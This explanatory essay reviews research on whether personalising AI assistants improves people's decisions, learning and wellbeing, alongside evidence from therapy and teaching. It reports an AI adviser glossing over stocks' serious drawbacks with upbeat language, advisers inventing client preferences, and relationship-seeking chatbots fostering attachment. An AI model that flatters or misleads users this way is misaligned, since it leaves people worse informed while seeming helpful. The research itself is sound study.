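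Finding out whether people decide better requires scoring their decisions. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving each participant an imaginary investor to play. One investor liked fast-growing healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends, and a third looked for undervalued companies and accepted risk. A financial expert had scored four stocks for each investor by how many of that investor's three preferences each one satisfied.

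Participants first told an AI adviser, in character, what they wanted. They then discussed each of the four stocks with it and ranked them. The researchers compared this ranking with the expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

In one part of the study, 29 people used both an adviser that tailored its advice to their stated preferences and one that did not. Their stock rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.31 on average after personalised advice and 0.11 after standard advice. The average for personalised advice was 0.48 when the adviser had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences, but −0.23 when it had not, which means that people in those cases tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

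These results are consistent with an adviser helping when it knows the client's goals and doing harm when it misunderstands them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With only four stocks, a person who ranks them at random will often get a high or low correlation. For two groups of about 30, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.3, which is more than the overall gain of 0.20. The difference between 0.48 and 0.11 was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't decide at random whose preferences the adviser would understand. Participants who explained their investor's goals clearly had probably understood them better, and might have ranked the stocks better with any adviser. The averages also imply that only seven or eight people had an adviser that misunderstood them.

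The AI advisers captured an average of 53% of the preferences of the investor who accepted risk, while a human expert captured 89%. Some participants confused financial terms, and the AI sometimes invented preferences when people contradicted themselves. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Current models should make fewer such mistakes, but some clients will still not know what they want or will use the wrong word for it.

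Participants' ratings barely distinguished the two advisers. The personalised adviser scored 5.72 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the other scored 5.76. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the personalised adviser, but the difference could easily be chance. It scored significantly higher only on whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed.

In the other part of the study, 31 people compared two personalised advisers, one outgoing and agreeable, the other careful and anxious. People rated their willingness to use the outgoing adviser again at 5.46, compared with 4.89 for the careful one. But their rankings agreed less with the expert's after the outgoing adviser's advice (average correlation 0.12) than after the careful adviser's (0.26). The outgoing adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks of the stocks, which may explain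 both results.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice. But they report no significance test for the difference in rankings, and 0.14 is well within the margin of error. A safer conclusion is that people preferred the outgoing adviser but did not make better decisions with it. Everybody used the same two personas, so this part of the study also did not test whether different people need different personas.

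If the gain from personalisation is real, it came from knowing the client's goals. For example, a stock that pays regular dividends suits a client who needs an income. A style preference such as "Be brief and use diagrams" doesn't help an adviser decide what to recommend.

### Working with a matched personality

None of these trials gave people a style of advice they had asked for and then scored their decisions. Most of the evidence on whether a matched style improves results comes from studies of personality, and the largest experiment measured the quality of people's work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, randomly paired 1,258 Americans with versions of GPT-4o instructed to be high or low in each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each pair spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think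 tank's annual report. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads' text and images, and how likely they would be to click on the ads.

Some combinations produced worse ads. The largest effect, 0.39 standard deviations, came from pairing extraverted people with a conscientious AI. Ads were also worse when conscientious people worked with an agreeable AI and when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one. In these pairings, the AI questioned people slightly less and took direction slightly more, so the ads may have suffered because the AI challenged fewer weak ideas.

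No pairing significantly affected participants' ratings of the teamwork after the researchers corrected for the number of combinations they had tested. The survey could have missed small effects, but a company that chose AI personalities by asking users to rate the teamwork would probably not have found the pairings that made the ads worse.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment tested. Ju and Aral assigned the AI personalities at random, so there was no group in which everyone got their best match. Their figure of 0.39 is the difference between a conscientious AI's effect on the work of the most extraverted people and its effect on the work of the least extraverted. On its own, it doesn't show whether the first group's work got worse or the second group's got better. On average, a conscientious AI led to worse text and an extraverted AI to better text, so giving everyone an extraverted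 AI that was low in conscientiousness might have produced much of the benefit without any matching.

Similarity between a person's personality and the AI's did not reliably predict which pairings worked. Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, but open people wrote better text with a conscientious one, and Ju and Aral could not fully predict the good and bad pairings in advance. They also didn't ask participants what kind of AI they wanted, so the study doesn't show whether extraverts would have chosen the AI they wrote their worst ads with.

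## Does tailoring improve wellbeing?

If tailored answers help people understand more and decide better, their wellbeing should eventually improve somewhat. Two British teams tested for this in 2025, each randomly assigning some participants an assistant that knew something about them.

### Advice based on personal facts

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and wellbeing, chose health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about a problem in that area. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to fill in the questionnaires again and say whether they had followed any advice.

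The researchers randomly divided participants into nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o gave advice on the person's problem. Its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific actions, and included personal information, which covered the person's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. Every combination occurred about equally often, so the researchers could compare about 1,000 people whose chatbot had personal information with about 1,000 whose chatbot did not, with the other instructions balanced between them. The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest instead.

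Giving the chatbot personal information about users slightly increased the share who reported following its advice, to 77.7% compared with 73.6% when it had none. It also raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08), on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. The wellbeing score combines 90 questionnaire items, including the WHO-5. A gain of 0.05 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

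The increase in people following advice can explain at most about a tenth of the average gain in wellbeing. At follow-up, wellbeing had risen by 0.11 more among people who had followed the advice than among those who hadn't. Even if following it caused all of that difference, an extra 4% of people following it would raise the average by only about 0.005.

The personalised advice may instead have suited people better, since those who followed it reported slightly more benefit from it than those who followed untailored advice. The gain may also be partly luck, because Luettgau and colleagues tested three kinds of instruction on several measures, and the interval for this gain only just excludes zero.

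### Compared with what?

The paper's full title adds that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which seems to contradict the gain of 0.05. The two findings come from different comparisons. These are the ways to judge the people who got personalised advice:

| Compared with | Difference in wellbeing at follow-up | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| People who got advice without personal information | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | Whether it helps if the chatbot knows about the person |
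| People who chatted about a hobby | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | Whether personalised advice does more for wellbeing than a casual chat |
| Themselves before the conversation | About zero | Whether they felt better than before, for any reason |
| People who didn't talk to a chatbot | Not tested | Whether the conversation was worth having at all |

Only the comparison with untailored advice isolates the effect of tailoring. The hobby chat differed in topic as well as in the information the chatbot had, so comparing against it can't show whether the personal information helped. That comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to take a problem to a chatbot at all. It is also less precise, because the hobby group had only about 250 people. Its interval includes a gain of 0.05, so the trial could have missed a benefit over hobby chat as large as the one it found over untailored advice.

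Luettgau and colleagues think personal information probably offset a negative effect of discussing problems, rather than lifting wellbeing above what it would otherwise have been. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By follow-up, that difference had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been chance. Judging from the figures, people who got untailored advice were still about 0.05 below the hobby group at follow-up, but this estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no deficit left to offset.

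The same kind of conversation can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot about topics such as guilt, depression or gratitude, while another 193 wrote about the same topics alone. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, especially on the negative topics. So talking to a chatbot about something painful may leave people happier than writing about it, but less happy than talking about gardening. Timing may also explain part of the advantage over writing, because the writers rated their happiness after about a minute with each topic, while the chatbot users had about five minutes for the first bad feeling to fade.

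Tailored AI usually looks most beneficial when its users are compared with people who get nothing. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot adapts its tone and suggestions to the user's mood and goals, and it recommends activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also improved more on measures of loneliness, belonging and resilience, but not on measures of depression, anxiety or stress.

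That gain is over six times the one from personal information in the British trial, but everyone with the app got the adaptive version, so it combines any effect of tailoring with the effects of the activities, the reminders and the expectation of feeling better. Giving some students an app with the same activities and a chatbot that did not adapt would have isolated the effect of tailoring. Three of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish or hold shares in it.

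### A month with a model that remembers

Products such as ChatGPT accumulate information about a user over many conversations, which a single 20-minute session can't replicate. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end.

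For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including the person's circumstances, preferences and feelings and the advice they had received, and the researchers added these summaries to Llama's instructions for later conversations. For the other half, Llama received no information from earlier conversations. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or UK government policy.

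People noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. They also saw a model with memory as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points out of 100) and afterwards rated AI in general as seeming more conscious (by 4.5 points). But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the conversations. It also had no detectable effect on their emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or their social health (mainly loneliness and contact with other people).

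This null result is consistent with the small gain in the advice trial. The comparison between the two kinds of topic had a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health. The memory comparison divided participants into groups of the same size, so it was probably about as precise and could have missed a gain of 0.05. The two teams also gave their models different information. GPT-4o started with a detailed account of the problem the person wanted to discuss, while Llama had to learn about people during its conversations with them. Half of Llama's users were debating policy, where knowing about someone's life is less useful.

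Memory may also have added less than expected because people can mistake a friendly manner for knowledge about them. Even when Llama had no memory, people rated its warmer versions as more personalised than its colder ones, by about 13 points out of 100.

### Warmth, habit and attachment

Kirk and colleagues varied this warmth with a trained "steering vector", a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations as it produced each answer. Adding it made Llama "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, talked about feelings and experiences as if it had them, and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. Subtracting it made Llama formal and distant. Each participant got one of five strengths, from strongly distant to strongly relationship-seeking, for the whole month.

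The trial assigned warmth at random, so it did not test tailoring, but warmth is one of the qualities that ChatGPT users can now adjust in a menu. In the first conversation, people rated warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from lower ratings of the warm models, and the rest from higher ratings of the distant ones. A company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. PRISM-X could not have detected this change because it had only one round of conversations.

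People became more attached to the warm models even as they found them less appealing. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Averaged over the month, these ratings were 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with distant ones, and the difference grew over time. People with relationship-seeking models also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and relied on the model slightly more. At the end, they rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. The warmest models were less appealing than moderately warm ones and produced less attachment.

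Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Over the month, sadness at the end of the week rose while enjoyment fell for 23% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one.

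That is a strong term for a pattern that depends on the direction of two trends, regardless of their size, one of which was measured with a single question. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something without depending on it.

Relationship-seeking models did not improve emotional or social health. Compared with distant models, they changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly more positive right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this effect faded over the month. These results are evidence against a large benefit or a large harm within four weeks.

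The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their emotions every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. As in the advice trial, the interpretation depends on the comparison group. Another 1,506 people had a single session and then no contact with the model for a month. Compared with them, the people who discussed their emotions were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. This suggests that emotional conversations did no harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

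Four weeks may be too short for an attachment to crowd out other parts of a person's life. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those who were using it more intensively or more personally at the end of the year tended to have lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained much of the link.

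We would expect this pattern if chatbots displaced friends, but also if people turned to chatbots after losing friends. Zhang and colleagues measured final chatbot use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users took part in that survey. The researchers also didn't vary or measure tailoring, so their study is a reason to run longer trials but provides little evidence about what those trials would find.

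### Messages that people prefer

The warm models became less appealing over time, but even messages that people continue to prefer may not improve their lives. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite a diet chatbot's standard messages about each user's food diary. When 20 people compared the messages in pairs, they preferred the rewritten one about 65% of the time. The researchers then ran a seven-week trial with 81 people. One group got the standard messages, another got the rewritten ones, and a third also got counselling from a language model trained to respond to problems such as eating under stress.

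Neither the preferred messages nor the counselling had a significant effect on positive or negative emotions. One of 18 comparisons of how closely the groups kept to their dietary goals was significant, which is about what chance would produce. But each group had fewer than 30 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

It also tested only limited tailoring. All three groups got reports on their own food diaries, so that form of tailoring did not vary between groups. The counselling was tailored to the problem a person described but was not based on what their diary showed they had been eating. Several participants complained that the advice was too generic and asked for more specific suggestions.

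People may also benefit more from a version of an AI that they rate lower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic ones. Thirteen people are far too few to establish this pattern.

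### Getting what one asked for

Neither of the large British trials tailored the model to how people said they wanted it to respond. GPT-4o received facts about the person and their problem, and Llama received summaries of past chats. Those summaries could include preferences that had come up in conversation, but the researchers didn't ask people for style instructions and then follow them for only some participants. The trials therefore can't show whether giving the mortgage shopper brief answers about his money worries, if he asked for them, would spare him some anxiety or leave out something that would have reassured him.

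The closest experiment tested a preference for a conversation partner rather than a response style. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so only some people got their choice. The analysis included five-minute text conversations from 944 people.

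People who got their choice of partner were more satisfied, enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy from their partner. The difference was clear among people who talked to the AI but not significant among those who talked to a human. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI, so equally empathetic replies apparently felt more empathetic to people who had wanted an AI.

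The results suggest that giving everybody the AI would have produced slightly more satisfaction than giving everybody their choice. People who chose the AI were more satisfied with it than with a human, by 1.22 points. People who chose a human were also more satisfied with the AI, by 0.52 points, though this difference was significant only when the researchers pooled their two experiments. About a third of people chose a human, so compared with giving everybody the AI, matching changes average satisfaction by about 0.33 × (−0.52), or −0.17 points.

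The experiments compared the AI with an untrained stranger and measured ratings and later choices, not wellbeing, so they don't justify sending everyone to a chatbot. Even a short conversation changed what people wanted. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. An assistant may therefore have helped to create the user preferences it follows.

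Existing data may already allow a direct test of whether matching an AI's style to people's stated preferences improves their wellbeing. Before their trials began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how warm, sociable and friend-like an ideal AI would be. They used the answers, along with broader attitudes to humanlike AI, to sort people into "enthusiasts" (56%) and "sceptics" (44%). They then randomly assigned people to warm or distant models, with several hundred people in each combination of group and model. Pashler and colleagues required this kind of design for a fair test of learning styles.

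In their main results, however, the researchers use these groups only as a statistical control and don't report whether each group did better with the kind of model it preferred. The average effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, so warmth may have made no difference to anyone, or may have helped the enthusiasts and harmed the sceptics by similar amounts.

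## When has matching people produced real gains?

Psychotherapy researchers have often compared people who got the kind of help they wanted with people who didn't, a comparison that Kirk and colleagues left out. Matching has a better record in psychotherapy than in learning styles. Its record is better still in teaching, provided that lessons are matched to what students already know rather than to what they like.

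### Choosing a therapy

Some people with depression prefer talking to a therapist, while others prefer taking tablets. Swift, Callahan and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy*, combined 53 studies of such preferences, covering more than 16,000 clients. Clients whose preferences were met improved by 0.28 standard deviations more than other clients, and fewer of them dropped out.

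Later reviews agree about dropout but not about improvement:

| Review | Studies | Improvement with the preferred treatment | Staying in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues, 2018 | 53 | 0.28 | Odds of dropping out 1.79 times as high without it |
| Windle and colleagues, 2020 | 29 | No significant effect | Risk of dropping out 38% lower with it |
| *The Effects of Patient Preference*, 2024 | 26 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | Odds of keeping to treatment 1.55 times as high with it |
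| Johnson and colleagues, 2025 | 30 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27), depression only | Odds of dropping out 1.46 times as high without it |

The 2024 review, *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence*, also found that patients were more satisfied with a treatment they preferred, by 0.33 standard deviations across only six studies. A sceptic about tailoring would expect this pattern. *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes*, by Windle, Tee and colleagues (2020), found that patients who got their preference had a better relationship with their therapist, but it found no significant effect on satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

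Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies assigned treatments. Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes*, sorted their 30 studies into three designs. In six, patients who refused random assignment got the treatment they wanted. Those patients may have been more determined or less ill than the others, so comparing them with the others is unfair. In another 15, researchers asked everyone what they preferred and then assigned treatments at random, so some people got their preference by chance. This is fairer, but those who missed out may do worse because they are disappointed, which would make the preferred treatment look better than it is.

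Only the remaining nine studies (30%) randomly decided who would get a choice. Patients without a choice were then randomly assigned to one treatment or the other. Johnson and colleagues had too few of these studies to pool. Of the seven that measured depression, three found that having a choice helped and four found no effect. The three that measured anxiety found no benefit.

Johnson and colleagues left the six least reliable studies out of their averages, which may partly explain why their figure of 0.17 is lower than Swift and colleagues' 0.28. A true effect of about 0.1 would fall within the margins of error of both their result and the 2024 review's 0.06. That effect would be small, but Johnson and colleagues point out that other ways of improving an established therapy, such as giving therapists regular feedback on a patient's progress, add only 0.15 to 0.17.

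Even the 0.17 figure doesn't isolate the value of matching, because patients without a choice got a mixture of treatments, some better than others. Isolating it would require comparing patients who had a choice with patients who all got the better treatment, and the pooled figures don't include that comparison.

The choice in these studies was also a large one, between antidepressants and psychotherapy in 13 of the 30 and between two psychotherapies, or parts of one, in 11. A request for bullet points is more like a preference about how a therapist behaves during a session, and the evidence for matching those preferences is weaker. Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues (2021), in *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy*, asked 470 clients of trainee therapists what they wanted to happen in their sessions and found no evidence that clients did better when the therapist's approach matched. A later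 study of 366 adults, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Session-by-session preference matching strengthens the therapeutic alliance*, did link matching to a stronger relationship between client and therapist. That relationship is valuable, but a client's view of it is closer to satisfaction than to recovery.

### Does staying in treatment explain the gain?

Giving people the treatment they prefer may improve outcomes even if it suits them no better, because they stick with what they chose and so get more of something that works. This explanation is attractive because the effect on dropout is the most consistent result in the table.

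Lower dropout seems to explain only part of the gain. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients drop out of a treatment they prefer. If the odds of dropping out are 1.46 times as high for patients who don't get their preference, about 27 of every 100 drop out. To raise the average of all 100 patients by 0.17 standard deviations, the seven who stayed because they got their preference would each have to gain about 2.5 standard deviations from staying, far more than a course of therapy usually achieves. If they each gained half a standard deviation, the average would rise by about 0.03, a fifth of the gain that Johnson and colleagues found and about half of the 0.06 in the 2024 review.

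Patients can also persist in ways that dropout figures don't measure, such as attending more regularly or practising between sessions. But persistence doesn't guarantee improvement. Johnson and colleagues describe a trial of 60 people in which patients whose treatment matched a strong preference were more likely to start it and keep to it, yet their depression did not improve more.

In *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008), the Preference Collaborative Review Group combined the individual records of 1,594 patients from eight trials of treatments for back pain and similar conditions. Patients who happened to get the treatment they preferred improved more than patients who had no preference, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also improved more than patients who got a treatment they didn't want, by 0.15 standard deviations, but that difference could have been due to chance.

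The disappointed patients did no worse than the indifferent ones, and they were more likely to return their follow-up questionnaires. Returning a questionnaire isn't the same as continuing treatment, so this doesn't disprove the persistence argument, but it does suggest another cause. Patients may have put more effort into a treatment they believed in, or they may simply have rated their pain more favourably, since they knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own outcomes.

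### Matching help to knowledge

Suppose the mortgage shopper and an experienced mortgage broker both read a step-by-step explanation of how a fixed rate becomes a variable one. The shopper needs every step, but the broker already knows them and has to check each one against her own knowledge before she gets to the part that is new. Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect.

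Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. People who know a subject get around this limit by treating many details as one familiar unit. Beginners can't, so without guidance they search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves them little capacity for learning. Guidance takes the place of the knowledge they lack. For people who already have that knowledge, the same guidance duplicates it, and reconciling the two leaves them less capacity for new material.

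In an experiment by Kalyuga and colleagues, apprentices in a mechanical trade either studied worked examples, which had the solutions written out, or solved problems themselves. Beginners did better on later tests after studying the examples, and found the work less demanding. Once apprentices had more experience, solving problems worked better.

Experienced apprentices may differ from beginners in other ways, such as motivation. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly choosing which students to make more expert. All 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis, but about half got a version with extra examples and illustrations. The students then used a computer program on the subject, with or without explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned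 to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. So the effect didn't depend on the better-informed students being more able or motivated, although the better introduction didn't make them experts in the ordinary sense.

The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff and colleagues in 2025, covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little knowledge learned 0.51 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with a little, while students who knew more learned 0.43 standard deviations more with little support. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities.

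Researchers had looked for this crossover in learning styles and mostly not found it. If half the students in a class know the subject well, the shortcut for the value of matching gives the smaller of 0.5 × 0.51 and 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.21 standard deviations more than the best single lesson. If only one in ten does, the value falls to about 0.04, because a well-supported lesson already suits nearly everyone.

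These figures assume that the teacher knows which students are beginners and which are experts. If a short test classifies 80% of each group correctly, the value in the evenly divided class drops from 0.21 to about 0.12. A mistake is harmful because it takes support away from a beginner who needs it. Most people also fall somewhere between beginner and expert, so a teacher has to adjust a real lesson by degrees.

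### What tutoring software adjusts

Long before chatbots, tutoring software was making such adjustments without needing students to say how they like to be taught. Lynnette, a program for practising algebra, checks each line of a student's working, responds immediately to mistakes and offers hints. It also links every step to a skill, such as dividing both sides by a constant. Other programs start with worked examples and replace them with problems as a student improves. *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving* (Salden, Aleven and colleagues, 2010) tested this approach in a laboratory and a classroom.

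Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether language models use the same information. They took 75 moments from sessions in which parents helped their children use Lynnette, and asked three models to suggest what the parent should say next. Then they removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's mistakes, and checked whether the suggestions changed.

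By Borchers and Shou's test, only Llama 3 70B's suggestions changed significantly, and only when it was no longer given the student's mistakes. Suggestions from GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 8B did not change significantly in response to any of the five kinds of information. Borchers and Shou conclude that tutoring by language models was unlikely to match the best tutoring software.

The benchmark is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. It tested three models on five kinds of information, and one positive result in 15 tests is about what chance would produce. The negative results are also hard to interpret, because the test was hard to pass. Borchers and Shou compared the change in a model's suggestions with the difference between randomly paired suggestions, which nearly always concerned different moments in the sessions. A model could therefore have changed its advice considerably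 when information about a mistake was removed and still have failed the test.

Their measure of teaching quality has problems too. An automatic grader gave its highest marks to Llama 3 8B, even though that model sometimes produced garbled text. GPT-4o tended to correct students directly instead of asking questions that would reveal what they understood. That finding is easier to believe, since Weijers and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 did not teach well by default. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make better use of a student's mistakes.

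Gains can also depend on who makes the adjustments. Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?*, reviewed 217 studies of university students learning complex skills through simulations, such as practising on a simulated patient. The simulations worked better when the software decided how much help to give, and seemed to work better when students decided which task to do next and when. One plausible reason is that beginners can't easily judge how much help they need but do know what they want to work on.

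### Familiar subjects and health advice

Tailoring material to students' interests can also improve learning, even though interests are closer to taste than knowledge is. In 2013 the education researcher Candace Walkington published an experiment with 145 ninth-grade students who were using algebra software. For one unit, some got story problems rewritten around their interests, such as sport, music or films, while the others got the standard versions. Students with the rewritten problems solved them faster and more accurately. The gain was largest for turning a story into an equation, and these students were still better at that later, when everyone was using standard problems again.

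That lasting gain is more impressive than a high score on the rewritten problems alone. In this case an interest is partly knowledge, because a student who follows football already knows how points add up over a season and can use that familiar situation to work out the equation. But as with the personalised podcasts, the comparison with standard problems doesn't show that the interest had to be the student's own.

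Health researchers have tested tailoring on a much larger scale. A leaflet for smokers might cover weight gain for one reader and stress for another, depending on what each has said makes it hard to quit. In *Does Tailoring Matter?* (2007), Noar, Benac and Harris combined 57 studies of tailored printed materials, covering 58,454 people. The average correlation between tailoring and healthier behaviour was 0.074, equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. Some studies compared tailored materials with generic ones and others with no materials, so the average includes the effect of getting any leaflet. An effect this small hardly matters to one reader, but it can be worthwhile when a health service sends out a million leaflets.

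The leaflets were tailored mainly to people's behaviour, beliefs and obstacles, not to the style of leaflet they liked. A smoker who worries about weight gain needs different information from one who smokes to relax.

### Does a request to an assistant qualify?

Matching has therefore helped in two ways. Sometimes it takes account of a difference that changes what works for a person, such as how much they already know. At other times it meets a preference that affects whether people persist with something that works, as seems to happen in therapy. Following the mortgage shopper's request to "be brief and use diagrams" could in principle help in either way.

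Short answers suit people who already know a subject, but beginners also ask for them because long answers are tiring when every term is new. A request for brevity therefore doesn't reliably show expertise. If an assistant assumes it does when a first-time home buyer asks for short answers, it will give him an explanation suited to a broker and leave out the steps he most needs. The assistant would learn more about how much to explain by asking him what happens to his payments when the fixed-rate period on his mortgage ends than by relying on his settings.

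There is a better case that matching helps by keeping people reading. Suppose a long answer covers eight important points but only half of readers finish it and the rest take in nothing, while a short answer covers five points and 90% finish it. The average reader learns 4 points from the long answer and 4.5 from the short one. If 70% finished the long answer, the average reader would learn 5.6 points from it, more than from the short one. So whether "be brief" helps the shopper depends on how likely he is to give up. Most of the experiments on AI and comprehension could not detect this benefit, because they tested people who had agreed to work through the material, while the shopper at home can stop reading at any time.

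Persistence is useful only if people persist with something that helps. A patient who keeps going to an effective therapy gets more of its benefit, but someone who keeps talking to an AI because it is warm may get nothing more from it, as the month-long British trial suggested.

Some requests that look like matters of taste reflect a need. A blind man who uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud, may tell an assistant never to use charts. A chart without a description gives him no information, while a sighted reader may understand it faster than a paragraph. This is a clear crossover, since the better format depends on the reader, and the man's own request is a better guide to which format he needs than any questionnaire. Someone who reads English as a second language and asks for short sentences and common words may be in a similar position, as may someone whose dyslexia makes long blocks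 of text hard to read.

An assistant often can't tell these requests from ordinary preferences. "Keep it short" might come from someone in a hurry or from someone with a brain injury who loses track after a few lines. Requiring proof of a disability would be intrusive, and following the instruction usually does little harm as long as the assistant shortens the sentences and keeps the important warnings.

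## When do satisfaction ratings fail to track benefit?

Suppose the mortgage shopper reads his four-line answers to the end and gives each one a thumbs-up. How strongly his approval indicates that he benefited depends on why he approves. Ratings and results sometimes rise together, as in the experiment by Asher and colleagues, where the guided group enjoyed the session more and scored higher. But Tintarev and Masthoff's participants preferred the camera descriptions that gave them less accurate first impressions.

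When satisfaction ratings fail to track benefit, it may often be because people mistake an easy explanation for one that taught them something, or mistake agreement for good advice.

### Ease mistaken for learning

The best-known evidence for the first mechanism comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared polished lectures with active classes, in which students try problems before the teacher explains them. After 11 weeks of ordinary teaching, the researchers randomly assigned half the students to a lecture and half to an active class. The groups swapped for the next session, which covered a different topic. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester.

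*Are students learning as much as they think they are?* (Deslauriers, 2020) compares an active class and a lecture that covered the same content. All the students got a handout with about six problems. In the active class, students worked on each problem in small groups for about five minutes, and then the teacher spent about five minutes on the solution. In the lecture, the teacher spent the full ten minutes explaining the same solution clearly and smoothly.

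At the end of each session, students rated how much they felt they had learned and whether they wished all their physics courses were taught that way. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Students scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures, so a department that relied on these ratings would have chosen the less effective method.

Deslauriers suggests that beginners are poor judges of how much they know, that a smooth explanation feels like understanding, and that students take their own struggle as a sign that the lesson is failing. In interviews reported by The Hechinger Report, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Students in Knoll's experiment may have made a similar error when they felt surer of remembering the kind of material they preferred.

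Many people ask AI assistants to make things easier. The mortgage shopper's four-line answer is easier to read than six paragraphs, perhaps partly because it leaves out the difficult part.

However, harder lessons don't always get lower ratings. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. After active sessions, the students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and rated their feeling of learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. They had already studied in teams during their first year, so the format was more familiar to them. They also discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they had less time to feel lost.

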